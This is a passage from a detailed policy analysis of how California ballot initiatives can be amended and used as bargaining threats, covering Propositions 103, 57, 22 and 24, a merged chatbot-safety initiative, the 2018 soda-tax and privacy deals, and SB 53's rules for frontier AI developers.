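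A high vote threshold can deter even a sponsor that wants its own measure amended. In 2008 California voters passed an initiative requiring farmers to give their animals room to stand up and turn around. It allowed legislators to amend the law by a four-fifths vote. Farmers and the measure's sponsors then disagreed over whether it banned cages. According to CalMatters, the Humane Society put a second initiative on the ballot instead of asking legislators to take on some of the state's most powerful agricultural interests.

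### What counts as an amendment

Legislators can try to avoid an initiative's conditions for amendment by passing a separate law on the same subject. If somebody sues, a court must decide whether the new law amends the initiative.

*People v. Kelly* shows how small a change can count as amending a law that voters approved. Proposition 215, which California voters passed in 1996, let patients grow and possess marijuana for medical use. It set no numerical limit, and courts read it as allowing any amount reasonably related to a patient's current needs. It also had no clause letting the legislature amend it. In 2003 legislators set a limit of eight ounces of dried marijuana, unless a doctor said the patient needed more. Two years later police found about 12 ounces at the home of a patient who used one or two ounces a week. At his trial the prosecutor repeatedly told the jury that the law allowed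 him only eight ounces.

The supreme court held that the limit could not restrict the defence that voters had given to patients. It wrote that an amendment includes any law that changes an initiative "by taking away from it", and the legislators had taken away part of what patients could lawfully possess. JURIST's *California Supreme Court rejects medical marijuana limits* (2010) quotes the court as calling the legislature "powerless to act on its own" in such cases.

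The legislators were not trying to defeat Proposition 215. A fixed number is easier for patients and police to apply than a "reasonable" amount. The court conceded that its result might seem overly strict, and it thought a court in any other state would almost certainly have upheld the limit. Senator John Vasconcellos, who wrote the 2003 law, noticed the problem within a year. The legislature passed his correction, but Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger vetoed it.

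Under the same decision, legislators may still pass laws by an ordinary majority in a "related but distinct area", or on a matter that the initiative "does not specifically authorize or prohibit". If voters had approved the merged chatbot initiative, legislators could still have regulated social media feeds. They could probably also have written rules for voice assistants, which the initiative did not cover.

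It is less clear whether legislators could have passed the default one-hour session limit in Adam's Law, since the merged initiative only gave parents a tool for setting limits. The state could have argued that a default was an issue the initiative had not addressed and would still leave parents in charge. A company could have replied that voters had chosen to let parents decide whether to have a limit. Legislators would have had to pass the rule before a court could settle the question.

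### When an amendment furthers a law's purposes

Many initiatives let legislators amend them only in ways that further the initiative's purposes. The leading case on such purpose clauses concerns Proposition 103, an insurance measure that voters approved in 1988. It ordered insurers to cut their rates by at least 20 per cent and required the state's insurance commissioner to approve later rate changes in advance. Legislators could amend it by a two-thirds vote, but only to further its purposes.

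In 1990 legislators exempted surety insurance, under which an insurer promises to pay if someone else, such as a building contractor, fails to meet an obligation. Amwest and four other surety companies had lobbied for the exemption, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. Both houses unanimously passed the bill, which included a declaration that it furthered Proposition 103 by "clarifying" how the measure applied to surety companies. Voter Revolt, the group that drafted Proposition 103, sued to invalidate the exemption.

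Amwest wanted judges to defer to the legislature on such a declaration, while Voter Revolt wanted them to decide the question afresh. In *Amwest Surety Ins. Co. v. Wilson*, George (1995) took a middle course for the state supreme court. Judges must presume that an amendment is valid and uphold it if "by any reasonable construction" it furthers the initiative's purposes. They may look for those purposes in the measure as a whole, its history and the ballot arguments, as well as in its formal statement of aims.

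The exemption failed even this lenient test. The court found nothing to clarify, because the rules that Proposition 103 replaced had plainly covered surety companies. Amwest also argued that surety rates were already stable and that the exemption would free the commissioner to concentrate on car insurance. George answered that voters had wanted advance approval to prevent future abuses, whatever an insurer's past record. They had also deliberately given the commissioner more work, so legislators could not further the measure by reducing it.

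George argued that judges should not defer completely to legislators about an initiative's purposes, because if they did, drafters would stop allowing any amendments and legislators could not fix even small drafting errors.

A second case about Proposition 103 concerned one of the measure's stated purposes, to encourage "a competitive insurance marketplace". The measure also prohibited insurers from using a driver's lack of previous insurance to set rates. In 2003 legislators let insurers offer a discount to drivers who had been continuously insured with any company, and declared that this would increase competition.

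An actuary for the state explained that people without previous insurance would pay for the discount. Suppose an insurer has 100 customers and must collect $100,000, or $1,000 each. If 80 of them get 10 per cent off, they pay $900 each, or $72,000 in total. The other 20, who had no previous insurance, must then pay the remaining $28,000, or $1,400 each, which is 40 per cent more than they would have paid without the discount.

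In *Foundation for Taxpayer etc. Rights v. Garamendi* (2005), the California Court of Appeal struck down the law. It held that legislators could not use the general aim of competition to undo a specific protection in the initiative voters had approved. Mercury, an insurer defending the law, conceded that an amendment must not "do violence to specific provisions" of the initiative.

In *O.G. v. Superior Court*, Groban (2021) held for a unanimous state supreme court that an amendment may sometimes contradict an initiative's text, though the two decisions above might suggest otherwise. The case concerned Proposition 57, the 2016 measure to which the proponents had added Governor Brown's parole provisions late. Proposition 57 required prosecutors to start every case against a minor in juvenile court, but it let judges transfer some 14- and 15-year-olds to adult court for serious crimes. In 2018,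 legislators ended nearly all such transfers.

A district attorney argued that the new law was invalid because it prohibited something that Proposition 57 expressly permitted. Legislators could amend the measure by a simple majority if their changes were "consistent with and further the intent" of the act. The district attorney read this to mean that an amendment had to be consistent with the act's text as well as its intent. Groban replied that almost no amendment could be consistent with the text, since amending a text means changing it. The court asked instead whether the new law advanced the voters' aims. Proposition 57 was meant to rehabilitate young offenders and send fewer people to prison, and the new law advanced both aims.

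Groban also explained why the medical marijuana case had come out differently. Proposition 215 had no amendment clause, so any change that amounted to an amendment was automatically invalid. Proposition 57 allowed amendments, and the court applied a "highly deferential standard" in deciding whether the amendment at issue furthered the measure's intent.

### Proposition 22 after the vote

Proposition 22, the measure that keeps app-based drivers independent contractors, was much harder to amend than any of these. Legislators needed a seven-eighths vote in each house, and their changes had to be consistent with the measure and further its purpose. Moylan told CalMatters she had looked at many ballot measures and believed a threshold this high was new. A spokesman for the campaign said the threshold would stop legislators from undoing the law while leaving room for "tweaks".

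The companies' drafters protected the measure in three more ways. First, any law that changed the drivers' status as contractors would automatically fail the purpose test, so even a unanimous legislature could not change that status without voter approval. Second, if a court invalidated any part of the section on contractor status, the whole initiative would become invalid, including the drivers' new benefits. Third, the text listed kinds of future law that would count as amendments, including any law that let an organisation represent drivers over their pay, benefits or working conditions.

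The third protection was aimed at unions, although the text never used the words "collective bargaining". Federal antitrust law generally prevents independent contractors from bargaining as a group unless a state authorises it, so drivers needed a state law to bargain. Proposition 22 would have required 70 votes in the Assembly and 35 in the Senate to pass one.

Several drivers and the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) challenged the measure in January 2021. That August, a trial judge struck down all of it, partly because the state constitution gives the legislature "unlimited" power over workers' compensation, the insurance for injuries at work. The companies' coalition and the state appealed.

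In the California Court of Appeal's *Castellanos v. State of California* (2023), a majority of the judges restored most of Proposition 22 but struck out the clause on representation. They reasoned that only courts decide what counts as an amendment, so an initiative cannot settle the question in advance. They also objected that the clause covered a subject the rest of the measure did not regulate, since Proposition 22 set minimum benefits for drivers but did not stop them from negotiating for more, together or individually.

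The judges also noted that voters saw no mention of the restriction in the official title and summary, the Legislative Analyst's analysis or the arguments on either side. The court was reluctant to treat the clause as a ban on bargaining because doing so would reward proponents for drafting "confusing, or even outright misleading, initiatives".

The ruling left the seven-eighths threshold in place. The court described it as "a bar so high as to be virtually insurmountable" and thought legislators would probably not even try to meet it. It also saw no apparent problem with the clause on contractor status. Drafters may therefore define an initiative's purposes narrowly and declare that certain changes do not further them, but they may not decide which laws count as amendments. A company that wanted to keep families out of court could presumably have declared that no right to sue would further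 its measure's purposes.

The state supreme court upheld Proposition 22 in July 2024, on a narrow question. In *Castellanos v. State of California*, Liu (2024) held that voters share the legislature's power over workers' compensation and could therefore make drivers contractors. He did not decide whether legislators could now give drivers workers' compensation without changing their status, as they have already done for some volunteers, or whether the seven-eighths threshold could lawfully apply to such a law. The state's own lawyers had acknowledged that the threshold "may be constitutionally problematic". The limits of the legislature's power were therefore still unsettled nearly four years after the election.

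The 2023 ruling against the clause on representation stood because nobody had asked the supreme court to review it. In October 2025 Governor Newsom signed AB 1340, which lets rideshare drivers unionise and bargain collectively while remaining contractors. The bill needed only a simple majority. Buffy Wicks, one of its two authors, later helped write the legislature's chatbot bills.

Uber and Lyft had dropped their opposition under a deal with SEIU, the governor and legislative leaders. In return, legislators passed a companion bill, SB 371, that cut the insurance the companies must carry for crashes caused by uninsured or underinsured drivers from $1 million to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per crash. Under the original seven-eighths rule, six senators could have blocked the bargaining bill. The union's lawsuit meant the companies could no longer rely on that rule, so they could demand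 less, but they still had enough influence to get a concession in return for accepting the bill.

### Proposition 24 and amendment by majority

Voters approved a privacy initiative, Proposition 24, in the same election as Proposition 22. It strengthened a law that legislators had passed in 2018 to keep an earlier privacy initiative off the ballot. Its sponsor, the property developer Alastair Mactaggart, let legislators amend it by a simple majority as long as their changes were consistent with and furthered its purposes. An amendment therefore needed 41 votes in the Assembly, compared with 70 for Proposition 22.

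Legislators have used this power repeatedly, mostly to extend the law:

- In 2023, AB 947 added citizenship and immigration status to the kinds of sensitive information that get extra protection.
- In 2024, SB 1223 added neural data, meaning measurements of activity in a person's nervous system.
- In the same year AB 1008, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, made clear that the law covers personal information held in AI systems capable of reproducing it.
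- In 2025, AB 566 required web browsers to include a setting that tells businesses not to sell or share the user's data.

At least one change, AB 335 in 2021, instead weakened privacy protections by limiting the right to opt out of data sharing when boat dealers and manufacturers exchange owners' details for warranty repairs and recalls. The exception is narrow and has an obvious use, since owners presumably want to hear about a dangerous fault.

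The record suggests that a simple majority and a purpose clause can keep a technology law current without leading to its repeal. The record is still short, however, and it's unclear how many weakening bills the clause deterred or how many would have passed without it. Even with a low threshold, the governor can veto an amendment. Newsom vetoed an earlier version of the browser requirement in 2024 and signed AB 566 a year later.

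The difference from Proposition 22 seems to reflect what each sponsor feared. Mactaggart wanted more privacy regulation, so new laws from the legislature were mostly welcome, and he needed protection only against laws that would weaken it. The gig-work companies wanted to stop regulation that legislators had already passed, so any new law was likely to threaten them.

### The merged initiative's amendment clause

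Section 4(b) of the merged text that Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk filed required any amendment to pass by a two-thirds vote, be signed by the governor, and be "consistent with and further the purposes of the measure". The supreme court interpreted nearly the same phrase in the Proposition 57 case.

Read literally, section 4(b) would have prevented the legislature from amending the law over the governor's veto. California ordinarily allows an override by a two-thirds vote in each house, but an amendment passed that way would not have been "signed by the Governor". A court might not have read the clause so strictly. Still, the governor's consent could not be assumed, because Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 only three months before Hiltachk submitted the merged text.

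The amendments allowed under the purpose test would have depended on the initiative's purposes. Section 2 of the initiative combines findings, declarations and a statement of purpose under one heading. Finding A is that any use of AI by children must be safe. Finding B calls for clear and enforceable standards "while encouraging new innovations", and describes the approach as balanced and one that "supports economic progress". The nine aims that follow all concern protections for children or ways of enforcing them.

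"Economic progress" therefore appears in the findings but not among the nine aims. A company could still have called it a purpose, because the list of aims begins with the statement that voters enact the measure "in furtherance of the findings". Under the Amwest decision, judges would also have looked at the whole measure. Two hypothetical amendments show how much the phrase might have mattered.

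The first would tighten the initiative by adding severe psychological harm to its definition of severe harm, as legislators later did in Adam's Law. It would plainly be an amendment, so it would need 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. With 50 votes in the Assembly and 25 in the Senate, it would fail even though 62.5 per cent of each house supported it. Those votes would have been enough under Common Sense Media's original initiative, which legislators could have amended by a simple majority.

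If the amendment did pass and a company sued, the company would argue that voters had chosen a balanced approach, and that a vaguer definition would slow innovation and harm the economy. The state would answer that the measure's main purpose was to make AI safe for children, and that the amendment made it safer. The Proposition 57 decision strongly favours the state, because judges would have to uphold the amendment if it fit any reasonable reading of the measure's purposes, even if the company's reading was also plausible.

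An amendment letting parents sue over the initiative's new duties would be a harder case. One of the nine aims is to "require the Attorney General to enforce" those duties, so a company could argue that voters deliberately chose public enforcement. But Proposition 57 had a similar aim, that "a judge, not a prosecutor" should decide whether to try a minor as an adult. The court read that aim as a limit on prosecutors rather than a guarantee of power for judges. By the same reasoning, the chatbot initiative's aim could be read as requiring the Attorney General to enforce the rules without barring parents from suing too.

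The second amendment would loosen the initiative by excusing AI companies with revenue below $500 million from independent audits for several years. Legislators put such an exemption into Adam's Law too. Suppose startups lobby for the amendment, every legislator votes for it, and the bill includes a statement that it supports economic progress.

The exemption would probably fail in court. It resembles the one for surety insurers, which also excused a class of companies from a central duty and passed unanimously. The initiative's ninth aim is to require independent audits of AI companies' compliance, with no exception for small ones. In the Garamendi case, a competitive market was one of the officially stated purposes, but that did not justify removing a specific protection. "Economic progress" has a weaker position in the chatbot text than competition had in Proposition 103.

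A smaller loosening might survive a legal challenge. The ninth aim doesn't specify how often audits must take place, so legislators could try to require them every two years instead of every year, arguing that auditors would then do more thorough work. That argument might be enough under a deferential test, and the phrase "economic progress" could strengthen it slightly. The phrase would matter most for changes like this, where the measure's specific aims leave room for argument.

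The initiative also lacked an instruction to interpret it broadly in favour of its purposes. Propositions 57 and 103 both had one, and Groban cited Proposition 57's when he rejected the district attorney's narrow reading. Without one, a company would have had another argument against an amendment that tightened the law, though probably not a decisive one.

The purpose test would have done more to protect children than to protect OpenAI, because it would have blocked most amendments that seriously weakened the law and allowed most that strengthened it. The two-thirds vote requirement would have obstructed both kinds equally, and it is the part of the clause that critics had good reason to oppose.

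The two-thirds requirement would have bound later legislators even if voters had not understood it. Amwest had argued that the ballot materials never mentioned surety insurance, and George replied that courts must assume voters considered the whole text. The clause on drivers' unions failed partly because its effect was obscure, but a two-thirds requirement is easy to understand. The Legislative Analyst did not mention the requirement, but that omission probably would not have given anyone grounds to challenge it.

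### Entrenchment as a defence against lobbyists

High barriers to amendment are also defensible, because a company that loses at the ballot box can hire lobbyists the next day, when the volunteers who supported the measure have stopped campaigning. If a simple majority can rewrite the law, the company needs to persuade only 41 Assembly members and 21 senators, probably with much less publicity than an election brings.

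The history of Proposition 103 supports this view. Courts struck down the exemption for surety insurers, the discount for drivers with previous insurance, and a law that reduced the refunds insurers owed their customers. Consumer Watchdog, the advocacy group that brought the Garamendi case under an earlier name, says that the insurance agents' trade association lobbied for a change in 1993 so that agents could keep their commissions. The group has an interest in presenting these cases as victories over lobbyists, but the judgments confirm that legislators passed the laws and that courts found them contrary to the initiative. In *Amendments to Prop 103* (2026), the group still relied on the same clause 38 years after the vote.

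Between June and August 2026, legislators weakened the audits in Adam's Law and its rules on telling parents about a child at risk. If voters had already approved the merged initiative, similar changes to its text would have needed a two-thirds vote in each house. They might then have failed the purpose test, because one of the initiative's nine aims was to let parents be notified when a child expresses an intent to harm themselves. Entrenchment would have preserved the parts of the January bargain that were stronger than what legislators eventually passed.

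In the insurance cases, however, the supermajority requirement did not protect the voters' law. Proposition 103 also required a two-thirds vote in each house for amendments, and the exemption for surety insurers passed without a vote against it. Few legislators have a reason to oppose a technical favour to a small industry when no organised group is watching. The supreme court used the purpose clause to invalidate the 1990 exemption in 1995, but only because Voter Revolt was willing to spend years in court.

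A chatbot measure would also have needed a sponsor willing to challenge amendments in court. Voter Revolt had written Proposition 103 and wanted it to stay strict, so it had good reason to challenge an amendment that loosened it. The companies' coalition intervened to defend Proposition 22 for the same reason. The merged initiative had two sponsors with different interests. Common Sense Media might have sued over an amendment that weakened the audit, but OpenAI would have had more reason to fight one that made the measure stricter.

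The best argument for keeping a supermajority requirement as well is that judges defer to the legislature. Lobbyists could ask for a series of small changes that a court might accept as reasonable one by one, such as less frequent audits or a longer deadline for a report. Only a high threshold in the legislature would stop those changes. But a high threshold also lets a determined minority block improvements, which is likely to do more harm for chatbots than for insurance because chatbots change faster.

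An initiative could reduce this conflict by letting a simple majority add duties or raise penalties but requiring two-thirds to remove or reduce them. Courts would sometimes have to decide which kind of change a bill made, but under a purpose clause they already have to decide whether a bill furthers the law. Neither OpenAI's first draft nor the merged text made this distinction.

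## Using an initiative as a threat in bargaining with the legislature

An initiative can change the law without going to a vote. Legislators who fear that a measure will pass can offer its sponsor a bill in exchange for withdrawing it. Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode AI has claimed that OpenAI had this kind of leverage in the talks on Adam's Law. According to Billen, the chatbot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media shelved in February 2026 still put pressure on the negotiators, as did the $10 million that OpenAI had pledged to it.

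### The 2014 rules on withdrawal

Until 2014, sponsors of a California ballot initiative could withdraw it only before they submitted their signatures. SB 1253, which Governor Jerry Brown signed that September, let them withdraw it until the Secretary of State certifies the measure, 131 days before the election. This made their threats more believable, because a sponsor that has already collected enough signatures has shown that it can reach the ballot. The fixed date also gives the sponsor and the legislature a reason to settle.

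The California Legislature's act *Initiative measures* (2014) opens with findings that present late withdrawal as a way to fix drafting errors. Darrell Steinberg, the senate leader who wrote the act, was more open about bargaining. He said in a statement published by the League of Women Voters of California that the change allowed "the possibility of reasoned compromise" between elected officials and an initiative's backers.

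Proponents may not take money for withdrawing a measure, but the same act expressly allows good-faith bargaining over legislation. A company can therefore drop its initiative in exchange for a law that saves it $100 million, even though it cannot accept $1 million to do so. Every proponent must sign the notice of withdrawal, so any one of them can keep the measure on the ballot by refusing.

### How much legislators will concede

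In a simple model, legislators would pass a law they value at V if nobody threatened them with an initiative. They value the initiative at I, which is less than V, and it has a probability p of passing. If it fails, they pass their own law. Refusing to bargain therefore has an expected value to them of p × I + (1 − p) × V, and they should accept any bill they value more than that. The most they will concede, relative to their own law, is p × (V − I).

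In a hypothetical example, legislators score their own chatbot law at 100 points. They score a company's milder initiative at 70 if a simple majority can amend it, because they could soon repair it, but at 20 if amendments need a two-thirds vote. The initiative has a 40 per cent chance of passing with a small campaign budget and 60 per cent with a large one.

| Largest concession | Small budget | Large budget |
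|---|---|---|
| Simple majority can amend | 12 points | 18 points |
| Two-thirds vote needed to amend | 32 points | 48 points |

Legislators would hold out for a bill worth at least 88 points if the sponsor had little money and the measure was easy to amend, but would settle for 52 if the sponsor was rich and the measure was hard to amend. The two effects multiply because money makes the bad outcome more likely and the amendment clause makes it worse. The larger budget therefore adds 6 points to the concession when the measure is easy to amend and 16 when it is hard to amend.

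The sponsor also has reasons to settle, since it might lose the vote and a bill saves it the cost of a campaign. Cash in a campaign committee's account is especially useful for bargaining because legislators can see it and the sponsor does not have to spend most of it if they give way.

An initiative is also a weaker threat if legislators expect officials to carry it out only in part. *Stealing the Initiative* (Gerber et al., 2001) found that officials often do this with winning measures. They may have opposed the measure, and they can neglect it where voters are unlikely to notice. If legislators expected officials to prevent half the damage from the rigid measure, they would score it at 60 instead of 20, and the poor sponsor's threat would be worth 16 points instead of 32. But the sponsor would also expect less from winning, so it would have more reason to accept a bill that officials had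 agreed to.

### The soda industry's bargain

By 2018 four California cities taxed sugary drinks, and others were preparing to. The beverage industry backed an initiative that would have required two-thirds of local voters to approve any local tax, not just soda taxes, when many taxes needed only a simple majority. City councils and county boards would also have needed a two-thirds vote to pass taxes and fees, according to KFF Health News' *Under Pressure, California Lawmakers Ban Soda Taxes For 12 Years*.

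The threat was severe because so much local revenue depended on taxes that had passed with less than two-thirds of the vote. Roughly half the local tax measures that voters had approved since 2012 fell short of that threshold, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California bans local soda taxes* (2018). The initiative would also have made some state fees harder to raise, which Brown called "an abomination". The American Beverage Association, which represents the soda companies, had supplied 85 per cent of the initiative's first $8.3 million in funding.

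Legislators published AB 1838 on a Saturday evening. They had passed it and Brown had signed it by the following Thursday, 28 June, the last day for withdrawing initiatives. The bill banned new local taxes on groceries, including soda, until 2031, but left the four existing soda taxes in place. The proponents withdrew their measure minutes after the signing.

In the model's terms, the industry had made I very low by threatening every local tax, and then asked for a concession on one product. State senator Scott Wiener compared the initiative to "a nuclear weapon" and voted against the deal, but called his colleagues' choice reasonable. Assembly member Kevin McCarty called it a terrible decision but supported the deal. The model treats the legislature as a single person, but some members liked the initiative. Senator Jeff Stone, who wanted taxes to be harder to raise, complained that the deal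 silenced the million people who had signed the petition.

AB 1838 also contained an unusual penalty for charter cities whose soda taxes were constitutional. California's constitution lets charter cities, which have adopted their own governing charters, make their own rules on local matters, including taxes. Under AB 1838, a charter city would lose all its sales tax revenue if a court found that its soda tax conflicted with the ban but was a valid use of this power.

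The penalty deterred local soda taxes for nearly five years. In Stockton, where sales taxes supplied about 35 per cent of the city's general revenue, a nonprofit collected more than 6,000 signatures for a soda tax but then gave up. Santa Cruz took a soda tax off its 2018 ballot. Its council considered one again in 2021 and thought the penalty "probably unconstitutional", but decided it could not risk a fifth of the city's general revenue to find out.

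The health charity Cultiva La Salud and a Santa Cruz council member instead sued to challenge the penalty. The beverage association and other business groups argued that judges should wait until a city had passed a tax. The California Court of Appeal disagreed in *Cultiva La Salud v. State of California* (2023), reasoning that a state could then protect any dubious law from review by attaching a penalty nobody dared to incur. It upheld a ruling that the penalty on cities was unenforceable.

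The court did not decide whether the ban bound charter cities. In November 2024, Santa Cruz voters approved a tax on sugary drinks of two cents an ounce by 52 per cent to 48. Opponents had spent $2.8 million and supporters less than $100,000 (Har, *Sugary drinks tax takes effect in California beach town despite state ban*, 2025). Industry groups sued the city, and on 29 June 2026 a Sacramento judge ruled that state law does not stop charter cities from taxing sugary drinks (ChangeLab Solutions, *A Victory for Local Voters and SSB Taxes*, 2026). In a statement sent to the food policy scholar Marion Nestle, a spokesman for the beverage association said the Sacramento court "appears to have ignored the law and the legislature's intent". The city expected an appeal and was still collecting the tax (City of Santa Cruz, *Court Rules in Favor of Santa Cruz SSB Tax*, 2026).

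Even if the ruling stands, the industry got a good deal. No new local soda tax took effect in California for almost seven years, which cost the industry $8.9 million by KFF Health News' later count. The ban presumably still binds counties, as well as cities without charters, because they lack the constitutional protection that Santa Cruz relied on.

Legislators got less from the deal, because it withdrew only one filing and did not prevent anyone else from submitting the same idea. The Court of Appeal noted that others soon sought to put a largely identical initiative on the ballot. The soda tax ban was an ordinary law, so a simple majority could have repealed it once the threat had gone, but a later bill to do so died.

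### The privacy bargain of the same day

On the day Brown signed the soda bill, he also signed the California Consumer Privacy Act, AB 375. This time the initiative's sponsor, Alastair Mactaggart, wanted to regulate an industry. He had paid for a measure that would give people more control over the data companies hold about them. Mary Stone Ross, a lawyer and former CIA analyst, did most of the early drafting.

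The industry objected mainly to the initiative's private right of action, which would have let people sue for $1,000 per violation. Mactaggart told IAPP (2018), an association of privacy professionals, that nearly everyone he met from industry had said some version of "we hate your private right of action". Technology and telecoms companies had launched an opposition campaign, whose committee had raised more than $2 million.

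Senator Bob Hertzberg and Assembly member Ed Chau took the initiative's text to companies and asked what they could accept and what would make them walk away. Mactaggart, the initiative's sponsor, avoided negotiating with the companies directly. The legislature sent him drafts, and he marked what his side would accept and sent them back. The companies had a strong influence on the wording through legislators. Mactaggart could still reject the result and take his initiative to the voters.

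The bill kept the right to sue only for data breaches and made the attorney general the main enforcer. It also narrowed the definition of selling data. Ross pointed out that the initiative had covered companies that share data for commercial purposes without being paid, which she thought was the more common practice. The bill was stronger in some places. According to the law firm Hunton (2018), it added duties to disclose what kinds of information a business collects and why.

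Legislators unveiled this version on 21 June and passed it unanimously a week later, a few hours before the deadline. Mactaggart said at the time that the legislature had engaged only in the last week (IAPP, 2018), but Hertzberg said the drafting and negotiation had taken months. Either way, the public had seven days to read the bill. Nicole Ozer of the American Civil Liberties Union, whom Mactaggart had thanked for helping to craft the bill, said the night it passed that it "utterly fails" to provide the protection the public wanted.

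Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor who had advised on the initiative, thought legislators supported AB 375 because the initiative would have been hard to amend. They disliked initiatives because amending one takes such a large majority, whereas their leaders had promised to clean up AB 375 later. Legislators who doubted the bill could therefore vote for it and expect to change it. The amendment clause has this effect in the model.

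The same flexibility worried Ross. During the negotiations "we had the hammer of the initiative", she told IAPP, "but now that hammer isn't there." By early August more than 30 industry groups had asked for immediate changes. Ross could legally have blocked the withdrawal, because the California Secretary of State (2018) listed her and Mactaggart as the proponents and both had to sign it. But the campaign's three leaders had agreed in writing to follow a majority vote, and she lost the vote two to one.

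Mactaggart said he preferred the bill to his own initiative, and that the legislature "never would have done it" without the threat. He could also afford to make the threat again, which he did two years later with Proposition 24. A sponsor without his money would have been in a weaker position after withdrawing the measure. The beverage industry could defend its bargain with lobbyists and political donations, but a group of volunteers may have no defence except a second petition drive.

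The two bargains of 2018 show that withdrawing an initiative can serve a regulated industry or constrain one. They also complicate the claim that legislators give the public a better chance to comment than an initiative does, because that chance depends on legislators having time. AB 1838 went from publication to law in five days, while the state requires 30 days of public review for an initiative.

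### Whether OpenAI's measure hung over Adam's Law

Some evidence supports Billen. In January, Jim Steyer told Axios that he would prefer a quick bill to a campaign. This resembles the deal Mactaggart made in 2018, and legislators who remembered that year would have recognised the similarity.

OpenAI also left the measure on file, although it needed only a signed letter to withdraw it. That month another proponent, Alexander Oldham, withdrew an initiative on nonprofits that develop AI, and the Secretary of State's office notified county officials on 26 February (Hackeling, 2026, *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26045*). OpenAI may have seen no need for a formal withdrawal, but the coalition that wrote to it in March evidently thought a formal withdrawal mattered.

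The merged text was also the kind of measure that gives a sponsor leverage, because amending it would have required a two-thirds vote and OpenAI's pledge would have covered the likely cost of gathering signatures.

The main problem with the claim is timing. If OpenAI had started gathering signatures when the coalition wrote to it on 18 March, it would have needed more than 18,000 valid signatures a day to meet the recommended April date. After 25 June, the measure could not reach the November ballot, so p was zero for 2026.

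OpenAI had until about 9 August to gather signatures, and a petition that qualifies too late for one general election can go on the ballot at the next, so a vote in November 2028 remained a remote possibility. By then Adam's Law would have been in force for more than a year.

The changes that helped companies came even later, in the amendments of 17 and 28 August, after the petition had expired. Those amendments reduced the audits and added the clause for companies that bar children. In 2018, by contrast, legislators and sponsors reached both deals on the last day for withdrawal. If legislators made the August concessions because of the shelved measure, they were responding to a threat that OpenAI could no longer carry out.

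The terms of Adam's Law also suggest that legislators did not give in to the initiative. The law lets families sue over the main protections for children, sets higher penalties and lets later legislators amend it by a simple majority. Legislators borrowed parts of the merged text, but Common Sense Media supported their bill and claimed to have written that text, so they could have borrowed from it without a threat.

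Billen's claim is in tension with Encode AI's own statements. In February, Encode AI and Fairplay had welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead with the measure. The two positions are consistent if Encode AI feared OpenAI's money more than the measure's text, and that is the more plausible version of the claim.

Even after the petition ended, OpenAI could spend the money it had pledged on advertising, a coalition or a new initiative for 2028, and an initiative can override an ordinary statute. But it is unclear how much of the money was available. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* describes it as a pledge and gives no breakdown of its use. A pledge is a weaker threat than the millions that the beverage industry had already put into its campaign by June 2018. OpenAI's pledge was also small compared with other money in AI politics. Forlini reports that OpenAI's president,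 Greg Brockman, had personally given tens of millions of dollars to a political group that opposed state AI laws.

OpenAI does not describe the talks as a bargain over its initiative. It told Forlini that its role was educational, and it mentions the initiative only as earlier work in its statement supporting SB 1119. Neither account rules out pressure, since a company using an initiative as a threat would be unlikely to say so. But in a Politico interview in May, Chris Lehane described a strategy that did not require a ballot measure. He wanted a "critical mass" of states to pass AI safety laws that the industry could accept, and he called this approach "reverse federalism" (Bordelon, 2026, *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*).

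Governor Newsom's veto was probably a stronger threat in August than the shelved initiative. The model also applies to a veto, with p as the chance that he rejects the bill. He had vetoed AB 1064 the previous October after heavy industry lobbying, and Sam Altman was trying to reach him in the last week of the session. Legislators who wanted a law in 2026 had good reason to make concessions to companies that might persuade him to veto another bill, even if OpenAI had never filed an initiative.

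## How AI companies have shaped safety laws outside the ballot

California enacted SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, in 2025 without a ballot initiative for or against it. Legislators wrote the statute but left each company to write the safety rules it must follow. In 2026, Anthropic also bypassed the ballot when it drafted a federal AI bill and circulated it in Congress. If rules shaped by companies turn out weak in these cases too, the ballot can't fully explain the weakness.

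### A law that enforces a company's own rules

SB 53 replaced a more demanding bill, SB 1047, also written by state senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, install a means of shutting it down and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of experts, who recommended more transparency about how companies manage risk. SB 53 follows several of their recommendations. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) describes the newer bill as a narrower approach that does not dictate safety standards.

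The main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It must also publish a report on each new model before release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

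Before SB 53, such a framework was a voluntary promise, and a company could publish one to reassure the public and then ignore it. The law makes ignoring it illegal, but lists only the subjects that a framework must cover. For example, a company has to explain how it decides that a model has become dangerous, but it chooses the threshold. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) also lets the company rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

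The law gives companies a reason to promise less, or to make vaguer promises. Suppose one company promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and a second promises to consider outside testing "where appropriate". If both release a model without any outside test, the first can be fined $1 million, while the second probably hasn't broken the law.

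Publishing the frameworks partly counters that incentive, because journalists, customers and legislators can compare them and embarrass a company that promises little. This pressure may matter more than the $1 million fine, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework.

### Who backed SB 53 and what it lost

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Common Sense Media supported it, as did CITED and Tech Oversight California, which later opposed Common Sense Media over the merged chatbot initiative. The listed opponents were business groups, including TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. No leading AI developer was listed as a supporter or opponent, although Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September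 2025, four days before the assembly passed it by 45 votes to 7.

OpenAI opposed the bill. In a letter to Newsom that August, Chris Lehane asked California to treat a company as meeting the state's requirements if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the code, and it had an agreement with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. That agreement was voluntary, so a company could have met California's requirements through a promise it was free to abandon. The enacted law includes a much narrower version, which lets state officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule only for incident reporting.

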